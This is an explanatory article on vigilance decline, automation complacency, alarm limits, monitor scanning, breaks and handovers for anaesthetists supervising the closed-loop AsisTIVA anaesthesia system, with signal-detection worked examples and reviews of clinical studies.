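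Later researchers found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task at which people get worse within three minutes. Pictures appear for 0.8 seconds each, and the viewer has to spot the few that last 1.12 seconds. How soon the decline starts and how far it goes depend on the task's demands, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025).

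These figures are group averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve seen in pooled results. A department therefore can't use Mackworth's work to predict the minute at which a particular anaesthetist will stop being reliable.

### Failing to see and failing to report

An observer may fail to report a signal because they can no longer tell it from the background, or because they see something but doubt it. Counting missed signals doesn't distinguish these causes, but psychologists have used signal detection theory to do so since the early 1960s.

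In an invented example, a trainee watches a simulated BIS trace for two hours and presses a button whenever she thinks a jump in the trace is a real change in the patient rather than electrical noise. Each hour includes 100 real changes and 1,000 bursts of noise. In the first hour she reports 90 of the real changes (hits) and 50 of the bursts of noise (false alarms). In the second hour she has 75 hits and 30 false alarms.

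The theory treats each jump as giving her a certain amount of evidence. Real changes give more evidence than noise on average, but both vary, so if we plot them along a line we get two overlapping bell curves. She picks a point on the line as her threshold and reports every jump that exceeds it. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Her threshold, written c, is measured from the point midway between them. A c of zero means she leans neither way, and a positive c means she is reluctant to report. The formulas are

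d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. (The z of 50% is 0, the z of 90% is 1.282 and the z of 5% is −1.645.) In the first hour her d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or 2.93, and her c is 0.18. The table also gives the second hour, and what would have happened if only one of the two numbers had changed.

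| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Second hour | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| If only her threshold had changed | 81% | 2% | 2.93 | 0.60 |
| If only her sensitivity had changed | 86% | 7% | 2.56 | 0.18 |

The watcher's stricter threshold for reporting a change would alone have reduced her hits by nine, compared with four from her loss of sensitivity alone. Most of her decline therefore came from reluctance to report changes. She also raised fewer false alarms in the second hour, whereas she would have raised more if she had only become worse at telling real changes from noise.

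In real experiments, most people who watch for rare signals raise hardly any false alarms. If the rate starts near zero, it can hardly fall, so a stricter threshold looks like lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that exposed the problem. Volunteers watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included lures, the names of animals that don't have four legs, which caused enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers pooled all the words, but when they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, they found that only the threshold had changed.

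Other psychologists criticised Thomson's conclusions, and Klein and Feltmate agree that his group left out much of the earlier research. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found a fall in sensitivity in the vast majority of them. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of those falls are artefacts but think dismissing them all is unjustified. That seems right, although nobody yet knows how many would remain after a reanalysis with better methods.

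The observer may also not be looking, or may be thinking about something else. During such a lapse there are no hits and no false alarms, which the standard formulas wrongly register as a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter threshold. Researchers can detect lapses by varying the strength of the signal, because an attentive person almost never misses an obvious one. One group applied this method to a large dataset that had appeared to show falling sensitivity and found evidence of lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies of this kind consistently find lapses and stricter thresholds, but only some find a loss of sensitivity.

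Late in a case, a supervising clinician might fail to act on a drifting BIS for two reasons. The first is a stricter threshold for acting, where the clinician sees the drift but decides to give it another minute. A closed loop probably encourages this, because it corrects most drifts by itself and waiting is usually right. The second is a lapse in attention, where the clinician doesn't see the drift at all, however large it is.

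### Why it happens

Researchers still do not agree on why attention fades during long watching. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek treat the cause as one of the field's central questions in their September 2026 editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*.

According to resource theory, watching uses up mental capacity faster than people can restore it. Helton and Russell (2015) identify this as the capacity for executive processing, roughly the ability to keep a task in mind and direct attention to it, rather than a general store of willpower. The theory fits the finding that people often decline faster on harder tasks, and faster still when they are short of sleep. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell further when the task drew on memory for locations. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite others in which memory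 load made no difference. They also complain that "resources" is often an abstract term. Some researchers have tried to give it a physical meaning by tying it to the brain's supply of glucose, but so far there isn't enough evidence to show that glucose supply causes the decline.

Other psychologists think that watching demands too little, so the observer gets bored and responds on autopilot or starts thinking about something else. In support of this view, people report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and in some experiments they do better when researchers make the task more varied or add a second one. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) lists the tendency to mind-wander, stress and motivation among the reasons some people decline more than others.

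In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested whether attention fades because people stop thinking about the task or because they can't sustain the effort it takes. One group of volunteers pressed a button for each rare signal, as in most such tests. Another group pressed it for every ordinary event and held back when a signal came, which was meant to lull them into responding without thought. If mindlessness caused the decline, the second version should have felt easy. Instead, performance declined on both versions, and volunteers rated both as similarly demanding and stressful. Other experiments also found that people end a long watch less engaged and more distressed than they began it, with larger changes on harder tasks.

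So watching is tiring, even though it looks like sitting in a chair. But the experiment doesn't quite rule out boredom as an explanation, because people may have been rating the effort of forcing their minds back to a dull screen every half-minute. Perhaps both accounts are partly right. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study in which people got worse at tasks with a low or high mental load but not at those with a moderate load, though they add that this result doesn't always replicate.

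A third explanation, which requires neither tiredness nor boredom, is that volunteers adjust to how rare signals are. They often start a watch expecting more signals than there are, and as they learn the real rate, they sensibly become more reluctant to report one. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 published studies that supports this idea. People at first reported more signals than had occurred, and over the session their reports fell towards the real number.

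Signal detection theory gives a way to see how strong this effect could be. If a proportion *p* of events are signals, and missing a signal is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm, then the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

Suppose the trainee has her first-hour sensitivity of 2.93, one event in 100 is a signal, and she considers both kinds of error equally bad. Her best threshold is then 1.57, at which she would catch only 46% of the signals, even though she is rested, attentive and making as few mistakes as possible. If she considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is zero and she catches 93%. An anaesthetist's weighting should be closer to the second case. But false alarms also cause problems, such as an interrupted operation or an irritated colleague, and these are immediate, while the harm from a miss is rare.

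People can also correct their expectations if somebody tells them how they are doing. Mackworth found that feedback could reduce or eliminate the decline. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found that regular feedback lessened it by an amount that depended on the person's cognitive ability. A supervising clinician gets very little such feedback. If the patient wakes up well, the clinician usually can't know whether there was anything to notice.

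Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will fully explain why attention fades, and for anaesthesia there is little need to choose one. A clinician who learns that faults are rare would be slower to speak up, and monotony would make lapses more likely. Both could happen even in a short case, whereas depletion of mental resources should get worse with every hour.

### Complacency

Unlike radar operators watching the sea, a supervising clinician is watching a machine that is nearly always right. This creates a separate problem called complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than is warranted because it has been reliable. A tired clinician may look at the pump display and miss what is on it, while a complacent one may be wide awake but looking at something else.

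The best-known experiment is by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Volunteers worked on a simple flight simulation in which they had to steer, manage fuel and monitor engine gauges. An automatic system corrected most of the faults that appeared on the gauges, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between correcting seven faults in eight and correcting little more than half. In the figures usually quoted, volunteers detected 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant and 82% when it kept changing.

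The volunteers with the constant system had evidently come to trust it, even though at its best it failed on one fault in eight. A closed loop that failed once in eight anaesthetics would never reach a hospital, but making machines more reliable doesn't prevent complacency. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) tested systems more reliable than this one and found that people monitored them less well as reliability rose.

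Other work also draws attention away from monitoring. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that when Parasuraman's volunteers had only the gauges to watch, the reliability of the automation no longer affected how well they monitored it. Complacency appeared when they also had manual tasks, and their attention shifted from the automated task to the manual ones. Eye-tracking studies support this, because people who miss an automation failure have usually spent less time looking at the part of the screen that would have revealed it. Moving that part to the centre of the screen did not help. Both novices and experienced operators become complacent.

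Merritt and colleagues also describe an experiment that tested a wider range of automation reliability. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with poor automation they caught fewer than people doing the whole task by hand.

Merritt's group surveyed 475 people online to look for a personal tendency towards complacency. Attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would check an automated system in imaginary situations, with a correlation of 0.42 in size, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The survey didn't test how well people actually monitor, so a department shouldn't use a questionnaire like this to decide who may supervise.

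Some researchers argue that looking away from a reliable machine is often reasonable. If a patient is bleeding and the pump has worked well for two years, the anaesthetist should attend to the bleeding. On this view, a clinician who misses a failure is complacent only if they had been checking less often than the risk justified. This definition is better but harder to apply, because it requires an estimate of how often the machine fails, and the trials of automated anaesthesia have been too small to give one.

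### How much of this applies in the operating theatre

Peter Hancock, a critic of vigilance research, argues that the decline in attention is largely a product of the laboratory. He says researchers give unwilling people a pointless watching task and then measure their performance. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in surveillance work, military monitoring and realistic studies of automated driving. They concede that motivation matters, and they mention a study of people reading mammograms, where a miss could mean an undetected cancer. In that study, the ability to pick out the signal did not fall with time.

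Watching an anaesthetic differs from watching Mackworth's clock in several ways that should help the clinician. The stakes are high. The work is varied, since the clinician also gives fluid, keeps a record and talks to the surgeon. Many warnings are sounds, and people are generally better at monitoring by ear than by eye, with less decline over time. The clinician can also hear a pulse monitor while facing away from it.

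The most important difference may be that clinical signals last. A skip on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment, while a low blood pressure stays on the screen until somebody treats it. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people show no decline in detecting signals that persist. But the clinician may still notice them late. In a 1978 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people each spent two hours watching a simulated air traffic display with 16 targets, looking for changes in the accompanying letters and numbers. They took significantly longer to notice the changes as the session went on. An anaesthetist who notices a thin patient's falling blood pressure late can often still correct it in time, but may not be able to do the same for a disconnected breathing tube.

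The number of things to watch may matter too. The National Academies' review describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance showed little or no decline, but they missed signals from start to finish. An anaesthetist with a dozen readings to follow may show no obvious decline after half an hour and still overlook things throughout the case.

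In other respects, laboratory experiments make supervision look easier than it is. Mackworth's volunteers saw a signal every couple of minutes. The Japanese investigators found no malfunctions of AsisTIVA in 60 automated cases. If each operation lasted two and a half hours and the anaesthetist looked at the display once a minute, that would be 9,000 looks without seeing a fault. Signals from the patient, such as bleeding, are much more common, so anaesthetists stay in practice at noticing them but get almost no practice at noticing machine faults. Real cases also last longer than most experiments, and some take place in the middle of the night.

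Researchers have tested working anaesthetists, mostly by giving them a small extra task during an operation and timing the response. In a study by Robert Loeb (1993), residents (American doctors training as specialists) had to respond when an abnormal value appeared on the patient monitor. They took about a minute on average. They were slower during induction, the busiest part of the case, than during maintenance, probably because they had too much to do. A slow response can mean that the anaesthetist's mind has wandered or that both hands are on the patient's airway. Response time alone doesn't show which, so it is a poor guide to mind-wandering.

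Jason Slagle and Matthew Weinger (2009) measured how quickly anaesthesia staff responded to a warning light during 172 general anaesthetics. Staff read books, journals or other material in 35% of the cases, nearly always when there was little to do, and they responded to the light no more slowly while reading. This suggests that staff choose quiet moments to read and have attention to spare then, though a light is much easier to notice than a subtle change in a patient.

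In a survey that Weinger described in 1999, most anaesthesia staff said they were seldom bored, but most also admitted to occasional extreme boredom.

Studies of night work and lost sleep have had mixed results. Caroline Cao, Weinger and colleagues (2008) compared 13 pairs of similar cases, with one case in each pair done by day and the other at night. At night the residents were in a worse mood and spent more of the maintenance phase monitoring and less of it on manual tasks. They rated the workload about the same, and the researchers did not detect slower responses to a warning light, though a difference could have been too small to detect with 13 pairs. Steven Howard and colleagues (2003) had 12 residents give a four-hour simulated anaesthetic twice, once after extra sleep and once after a night without sleep. After the sleepless night, the residents did worse on tests of alertness and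 some visibly fought to stay awake, but they did not handle the clinical problems significantly worse.

These two studies do not show that tired anaesthetists are safe. Both were small, and a resident who knows that researchers are watching may make an extra effort. The simulated problems may also have been the kind that wake people up. An anaesthetist would have to be alert already to notice a closed-loop system drifting with no alarm and normal vital signs.

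Automation could strengthen or weaken any of these effects. Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia*, name fatigue, boredom and the vigilance decrement among the reasons to automate. Automation does seem to lighten the work. In a randomised trial in vascular and chest surgery, Dussaussoy and colleagues (2014) found that automated control of propofol and remifentanil reduced the anaesthetists' workload.

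A lighter workload can help or harm attention, depending on how heavy the workload was before. Automating the pumps should leave the anaesthetist more attention for the patient during a difficult operation with heavy bleeding. In the third quiet hour of a routine case, though, it removes one of the few tasks that required the anaesthetist to look at the BIS and make a decision. Zaouter and colleagues treat the vigilance decrement as an argument for automation. It does support automating repetitive pump adjustments, since a machine doesn't tire of them, but it is also a reason to worry about the watching that the anaesthetist still has to do.

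A direct test would be fairly easy to run in a simulator. Researchers could let a closed loop run for two hours, corrupt the BIS signal without setting off an alarm, and compare how quickly the supervising anaesthetists notice with how quickly colleagues who have been adjusting the pumps by hand do. The Japanese trial did not test this because its purpose was to measure how well the machine held its targets. No study of automated anaesthesia seems to have measured it, although a small simulator study could easily have gone largely unnoticed.

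The closest evidence probably comes from research on automated driving, cited by Hemmerich and colleagues, in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. An anaesthetist has more to do than a driver whose car is steering itself, which should reduce lapses. But the extra work also draws attention away from the machine, and people in Parasuraman's experiments stopped checking the automation when other tasks competed for their attention.

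## Organising the watch: checks, alarms, scanning, breaks and handovers

It helps to organise the case so that an anaesthetist paying only average attention can still notice a fault, because telling them to concentrate harder won't keep them alert through three quiet hours. Much of this work comes before the patient is asleep, when a mistake can still be corrected without harming anyone.

### Before the patient is asleep

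The anaesthetist first confirms that the patient is within the operating range, meaning the patients, drugs and conditions for which the system has evidence and approval. For AsisTIVA, the anaesthetist starts with PMDA's exclusions, such as pregnancy and cardiovascular surgery. The trial also excluded people who couldn't wear the forehead sensor, have their blood pressure taken with a cuff, or receive repeat doses of rocuronium. An operation on the forehead would probably rule out automatic propofol from the start. A patient can leave the range partway through, for example if heavy bleeding makes a fairly healthy person critically ill, so the anaesthetist should check again whenever the operation changes course.

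The syringes are the next thing to check. PMDA accepted the system for use with propofol at 10 milligrams per millilitre, remifentanil at 0.1 and rocuronium at 10. Remifentanil comes as a powder that staff dissolve themselves, and its vial sizes include 2 and 5 milligrams. If someone dissolves 5 milligrams in 20 millilitres instead of 50, the solution is two and a half times the intended strength and so is every dose the pump gives, but the display would still look normal.

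A swapped syringe could be worse. In the Japanese trial, the remifentanil and rocuronium syringes were swapped, and the team found out before passing the breathing tube. Remifentanil starts about five minutes before propofol, and at the trial's starting rate the pump gives a 60-kilogram patient 0.3 millilitres a minute. If that syringe holds rocuronium, the patient gets 3 milligrams a minute, or 15 milligrams in five minutes. That is about 40% of the usual dose for passing a breathing tube, given to someone who is fully awake and might soon be too weak to breathe properly. The anaesthetist can guard against this by tracing each line by hand from the syringe to the patient and reading each label aloud to a colleague.

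AsisTIVA runs its own check at the start to confirm that the monitors and pumps are sending the information it needs over their wired network. This check would not detect swapped syringes, because both pumps would still be connected and working, or a cannula that had slipped out of the vein and was delivering propofol under the skin. In British guidelines on intravenous anaesthesia, Alastair Nimmo and colleagues (2019) advise keeping the cannula in view whenever practical. This takes some planning during surgery, because the drapes tend to cover it.

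The anaesthetist then states the plan aloud, for example "propofol and remifentanil automatic, rocuronium by hand, BIS target 45". This takes five seconds and matters because the system allows such a mix of automatic and manual control, and a colleague who has heard the plan may notice when the screen doesn't match it.

The team should also agree in advance what will trigger a takeover. PMDA sensibly leaves the decision to stop automatic control to the anaesthetist, but late in a quiet case the anaesthetist can be tempted to wait another minute. If the trigger is agreed beforehand, the anaesthetist has made most of the decision while fresh. The triggers below are examples for a department to adapt, and no trial has tested the numbers.

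| Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|
| The BIS signal-quality score stays below 80 for two minutes | The propofol and remifentanil doses both depend on BIS |
| BIS stays outside 35 to 55 for five minutes | The loop has had time to correct it and hasn't |
| The propofol target rises by half with no surgical explanation | The drug may not be reaching the patient, or BIS may be wrong |
| Blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment | AsisTIVA doesn't use blood pressure to set doses |
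| The patient leaves the operating range | Nobody has tested the system in these conditions |

The figure of 80 comes from the Japanese trial. Below 80, the anaesthetist judged the depth of sedation because electrical noise made BIS less reliable. Surgeons' electrical cutting tools often cause short bursts of noise, so a trigger that responded to every drop, however brief, would make the anaesthetist switch in and out of automatic mode repeatedly.

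Another check belongs shortly before the first incision, when the patient needs more painkiller than a few minutes earlier. Ito, Mitarai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* that anaesthetists still have to switch modes by hand at this stage, while also positioning the patient, giving antibiotics and writing up the record. To find a cue that surgery was about to begin, they studied videos of 110 keyhole operations at Kyoto University Hospital. Surgeons started covering the patient with sterile drapes a median of 7.7 minutes before the incision, and between 5.9 and 9.7 minutes before it in half the operations. The final safety pause came only a minute or two before the incision, too late for the drug level to rise. The first drape is therefore a good reminder to check the mode, the painkiller and the cannula. Ito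 and colleagues also built a camera system that recognised draping in 95 of 96 videos, with a median error of 19 seconds, so a machine may eventually give the reminder.

### Where to set the alarms

AsisTIVA sounds an alarm when BIS or the twitch count crosses a set limit, and the patient monitor does the same for blood pressure, oxygen and other readings. Narrow limits catch more real problems but also produce more false alarms. When real problems are rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones.

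Suppose one event that needs action occurs in every 100 hours of automatic mode. With narrow limits, the alarm detects 98% of these events (its sensitivity) and gives two false alarms an hour. In 100 hours, that makes an average of 0.98 real alarms and 200 false ones, so about 0.5% of alarms are real (0.98 / 200.98). With wide limits, the alarm detects 90% of events and gives one false alarm every five hours, so about 4% of alarms are real (0.90 / 20.90). The table gives the same figures for 10,000 hours, or roughly 3,300 three-hour operations.

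| Over 10,000 hours | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
|---|---|---|
| Real events caught, out of 100 | 98 | 90 |
| Real events missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.5% | 4.3% |

Narrow limits catch eight more events but produce 18,000 more false alarms, or 2,250 for each extra event. If an anaesthetist needs ten seconds to check and silence each one, the extra alarms take up only 50 hours out of 10,000. The more serious problem is that someone who has learned that 199 alarms in 200 are false may dismiss the real one too.

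Suppose wide limits trigger an alarm for 90 of 100 events and narrow limits for 98. If the anaesthetist acts in time on 95% of real alarms with wide limits, they deal with 85.5 events (90 × 0.95). With narrow limits, they would have to act on about 87% of real alarms to do as well (85.5 / 98). If the extra false alarms pull their response below that level, narrow limits protect fewer patients. This calculation leaves out events that the anaesthetist notices without an alarm, but it shows that a fairly small loss of trust in the alarm can cancel the benefit of narrow limits.

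Schmid, Göpfert and colleagues (2011), in *The wolf is crying in the operating room*, counted 8,975 alarms during 25 heart operations. That is 359 per operation, which APSF (2019) gives as about 1.2 a minute. About 80% had no effect on treatment, according to OpenAnesthesia's *clinical alarms and alarm fatigue*, which still leaves roughly 72 useful alarms per operation, or one every four minutes. The share of alarms that are real is 40 times lower in the worked example with narrow limits, because faults are much rarer than changes in a heart patient's blood pressure. A fault alarm set as sensitively could easily be less reliable than the alarms anaesthetists already complain about. APSF adds that manufacturers deliberately choose sensitive default limits, so an anaesthetist who keeps the defaults is using limits something like those in the left-hand column.

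The evidence that frequent alarms slow staff down is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of hospital alarms were false or clinically unimportant, and warns that staff may respond slowly or switch the alarms off. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

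*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the effect using 396,011 alarms logged in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to a high-severity alarm by one second, while about five extra an hour slowed the response to a low-severity alarm by the same amount. Staff can confirm an alarm without understanding it, and an emergency department differs a good deal from an operating theatre. Still, these results suggest that people keep responding quickly to the alarms they take most seriously, even when alarms are frequent, which is a reason to keep those serious alarms few and distinct.

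Schmid, Goepfert and Reuter, in *Patient monitoring alarms in the ICU and in the operating room*, rank detecting life-threatening events as the most important purpose of alarms and say that an alarm must not miss one. Low oxygen, a disconnected breathing tube and a stopped pump are all such events, and they justify sensitive settings however many false alarms those cause. A slow drift in BIS can wait until the anaesthetist next checks the monitor, so its alarm is better set with wider limits and, if the equipment allows, a short delay before it sounds.

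Some alarms stop when the reading returns to normal, while others, which OpenAnesthesia calls latched, continue until someone dismisses them. Latching is useful in a closed loop. If BIS jumps to 70 and the loop brings it down within a minute, an unlatched alarm will stop, and an anaesthetist who was busy with the airway may never ask why BIS rose.

Even well-chosen limits on BIS can miss a problem that develops slowly. The loop holds BIS near 45 by changing the dose, so the dose can drift a long way while BIS stays within its limits. The alarms described in PMDA's published report cover BIS, the twitch count and lost communication, but not an unusual dose, so the anaesthetist has to look for that.

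### How to look during the case

A good scan compares the patient, the readings and the doses. The anaesthetist first checks the patient's chest movement, skin colour and cannula, the blood in the suction bottle, and the stage of the operation. They then predict what the screen will show before looking at it. AsisTIVA displays trends for BIS, twitches, blood pressure and heart rate next to the estimated concentration of each drug, so checking the prediction takes only a few seconds.

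Suppose the surgeon has finished the painful part of an operation and is washing out the abdomen. The propofol target was 3.0 micrograms per millilitre at the last scan. The anaesthetist expects a BIS of about 45 and a slightly lower propofol target, perhaps 2.8, but the screen shows a BIS of 46 and a target of 3.8. A glance at BIS alone would be reassuring, but having predicted a lower target, the anaesthetist can see that the rise needs explaining. They should check the cannula and the BIS signal before doing anything else.

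Predicting also gives the anaesthetist feedback that supervision otherwise lacks, because each prediction turns out roughly right or wrong. Feedback helped volunteers stay attentive in a study by Robison and colleagues, so it may help here too. The argument is indirect, though, and worth testing in a simulator.

How often to scan is a matter of judgement. ASA requires staff to measure and evaluate blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and they can easily do a full scan with each reading, which makes 30 scans in a two-and-a-half-hour operation. They should also scan after any alarm, change of position or new stage of surgery. A disconnected breathing tube needs an alarm because staff must notice it in less than five minutes.

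Two studies measured how much time anaesthetists spend looking at their monitors, though the participants were setting the doses themselves. Simon Ford and colleagues (2010) covertly watched anaesthetists in real operations and found that they looked at the monitor only about 5% of the time, mostly in glances of a second or two. Christian Schulz and colleagues (2011) tracked anaesthetists' eyes in a simulator and found that they looked at the monitor about 20% of the time when all was well and 30% during a crisis. The teams used different methods, but much of the gap probably arises because people in a simulator expect trouble. A department that tests supervision only in a simulator is likely to overestimate how often its staff look at the screen on an ordinary day.

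Experts seem to scan differently from trainees. *An observational study using eye tracking* recorded the gaze of senior anaesthetists and trainees during simulated severe bleeding after childbirth. The senior anaesthetists spread their gaze more widely, paid more attention to the monitoring and looked longer at the lost blood. But they carried out only slightly more of the expected treatment (80% against 73%), a difference that could be due to chance. Teaching trainees to copy an expert's eye movements may therefore achieve little unless they also learn what the expert is looking for.

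The display could also help. Ljubenovic, Said and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, attribute two-thirds of preventable complications in anaesthesia to inadequate awareness of the situation. They compared an ordinary monitor with one that shows the patient's state as an animated figure instead of numbers. In a closed-loop system, it would help if the screen clearly marked when a dose leaves the range expected for that patient, because comparing the dose with that range is the check people are most likely to skip.

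### Reading, phones and other side tasks

Nobody watches a monitor continuously for three hours, and an anaesthetist with nothing else to do may start daydreaming. The safest side tasks make the anaesthetist look at the patient or the screen again, such as writing down readings by hand, adding up blood loss or explaining the propofol trend to a trainee. Preparing drugs for the next patient does not do this, but it has a clear end and keeps the anaesthetist standing. A phone is a poor choice because it keeps the anaesthetist looking at it and there is always more to read.

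Studies of real cases are more reassuring. Slagle and Weinger found that staff read in about a third of cases without responding more slowly to a warning light. In 2018, they and other colleagues looked at a wider range of activities and saw staff do things unrelated to the patient's care in just over half of 319 cases. Personal internet use was the most common. Staff mostly chose times when the workload was low, and the researchers could rarely link these activities to anything going wrong. David Wax and colleagues (2012) compared computer logs with vital signs in about 1,000 anaesthetics and found that blood pressure and heart rate were no less stable when staff were using the computer for something other than the patient's record.

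Anaesthesia staff may underestimate how often their phones distract them. Hüseyin Pınar and colleagues (2016) surveyed 955 anaesthesia staff in Turkey about smartphones. About 87% said a phone had never distracted them while they were looking after an anaesthetised patient, but 41% had seen one distract a colleague.

The observational studies show that experienced staff are good at choosing a quiet moment to read, but a few hundred cases include too few rare, silent events to show that reading is safe when one occurs. The studies also come from ordinary anaesthetics, where staff have to stop reading every so often to adjust the pumps. Automatic mode removes that interruption and makes the quiet stretches longer.

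Clinicians should put phones and books away during induction, the first incision, any change in the patient's position and waking, and for several minutes after an alarm or a surprising dose. This rule is more workable than an outright ban, which would be hard to enforce and might only replace reading with daydreaming. At other times, a side task should be short enough to finish before the next scan. The pulse tone should stay loud enough to hear, and clinicians should not wear headphones.

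### Breaks

Scanning well for several hours is tiring, and a break is the obvious remedy, as it was for Mackworth's volunteers. Under the presence rules, another qualified person has to take over during the break, such as the spare anaesthetist that the British guidance recommends. ASA's monitoring standard doesn't limit how long one person may watch. A short break about every two hours seems a reasonable starting point, but that interval is based on judgement, not a trial.

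PMDA's training condition for AsisTIVA also applies to the relieving anaesthetist, so a department that trains only one or two anaesthetists has nobody else who can relieve them.

Breaks appear to do patients no harm, and may help them. According to Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, *Anesthesia Care Handovers and Risk of Adverse Outcomes*, a study of 140,754 anaesthetics at an American hospital, found 7% lower odds of death or serious complications with a temporary break. This doesn't prove that breaks protect patients, because anaesthetists are more willing to leave a stable patient than an unstable one. But breaks could plausibly help, because someone who hasn't watched a reading creep upwards for an hour may notice at once that it is too high. Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues (1982) collected reports of near-disasters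 in anaesthesia and found that a relieving anaesthetist had discovered a problem more often than the exchange had caused one.

### Why the handover studies disagree

In a complete handover, the first anaesthetist leaves and doesn't return, taking with them anything they know but haven't said. Philip Jones, who worked on a large Canadian study of handovers, gave Western News the example of a breathing tube that went in only when he wiggled a finger to the right. If the tube later comes out and the new anaesthetist doesn't know this trick, they may be unable to put it back.

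The Canadian study covered 313,066 major operations in Ontario, 5,941 of them with a complete handover. Within 30 days, 44% of patients with a handover had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. But the groups were very different, with operations averaging 321 minutes when there was a handover and 199 when there wasn't. After adjusting for duration, age, illness and type of surgery, the researchers still found a gap of 6.8 percentage points, or one more patient harmed for every 15 handovers if the handover was the cause. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* found a similar pattern in 102,156 heart operations in the same province, with more deaths at 30 days and at one year.

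Other cohorts have produced different results. *Anesthesia Care Handovers and Risk of Adverse Outcomes*, a study of 140,754 American anaesthetics, found that each additional handover was associated with 4% lower odds of death or serious complications, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zou and colleagues combined 14 studies with more than a million patients and concluded that handovers raise the risk of death or serious illness by 44%. That figure is hard to accept because most of the adjusted estimates in their table lie between a 10% reduction and a 25% increase, and no weighted average of such numbers comes to 44%. They seem to have included unadjusted figures in the calculation. The studies also varied so much that a single average wouldn't mean much even if it were right.

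The only randomised trial in the review is HandiCAP, published as *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022). Twelve German centres randomly assigned 1,817 patients in ASA class 3 or 4 to a complete handover or to none. The median time under anaesthesia was 267 minutes, and the first handover came at a median of 144 minutes. Within 30 days, 30% of patients in the handover group and 33% in the no-handover group had died, been readmitted or had a serious complication. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.8 percentage points lower with a handover to 1.9 points higher. This is evidence against a harm as large as the one in Ontario, at least for the kind of handover tested.

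Shared causes almost certainly explain part of the link between handovers and complications. An operation that goes badly runs late, and is then more likely to need a second anaesthetist. In *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, patients with a handover were slightly younger and less likely to have had high blood pressure beforehand, but their operations were longer and more complex, and they lost more blood. Researchers can adjust for the length of an operation, but insurance and billing records don't show whether it was long because the surgeon was careful or because an artery was bleeding. Random assignment solves this problem, which is a good reason to give HandiCAP more weight than any single cohort.

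But HandiCAP tested handovers under good conditions. Melanie Meersch-Dini, who presented the trial for Rethinking Clinical Trials, said it included no operations at night or at weekends, when a handover is more likely to involve two tired people. In the German system, a senior anaesthetist supervises three or four rooms, so somebody who knew about the patient often remained after the handover, whereas in Canada one doctor usually looks after one patient. None of the German centres used a standard handover protocol, although the researchers told staff what information to pass on. A planned daytime handover between alert colleagues probably does little or no harm, but nobody seems to have settled whether a hurried one at night does.

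### Handing over a patient in automatic mode

An ordinary handover covers the patient's history, the operation, the airway, the drugs, the blood loss and the plan. Zou and colleagues describe a checklist with more than 24 items, and say that there is no universally accepted standard for what to include. The evidence for such tools is modest. *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies of shift handovers between surgical doctors, found that nearly 93% of the studies only compared results before and after a change, which makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. A short written list still seems worthwhile, since it takes little effort and people forget things.

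Someone taking over a case in automatic mode can miss some of what they would normally pick up. The outgoing anaesthetist can usually explain the pump settings because they chose them, but in automatic mode the software chose them, and the anaesthetist may not have thought about them for an hour. The handover therefore needs some extra items.

| Extra item | Example |
|---|---|
| Mode of each drug | Propofol and remifentanil automatic, rocuronium by hand |
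| Recent course of the doses | Propofol target steady at 2.8 for an hour, then 3.2 since the surgeon moved to the bowel |
| Known problems with the readings | BIS jumps by ten whenever the surgeon uses the electrical cutting tool |
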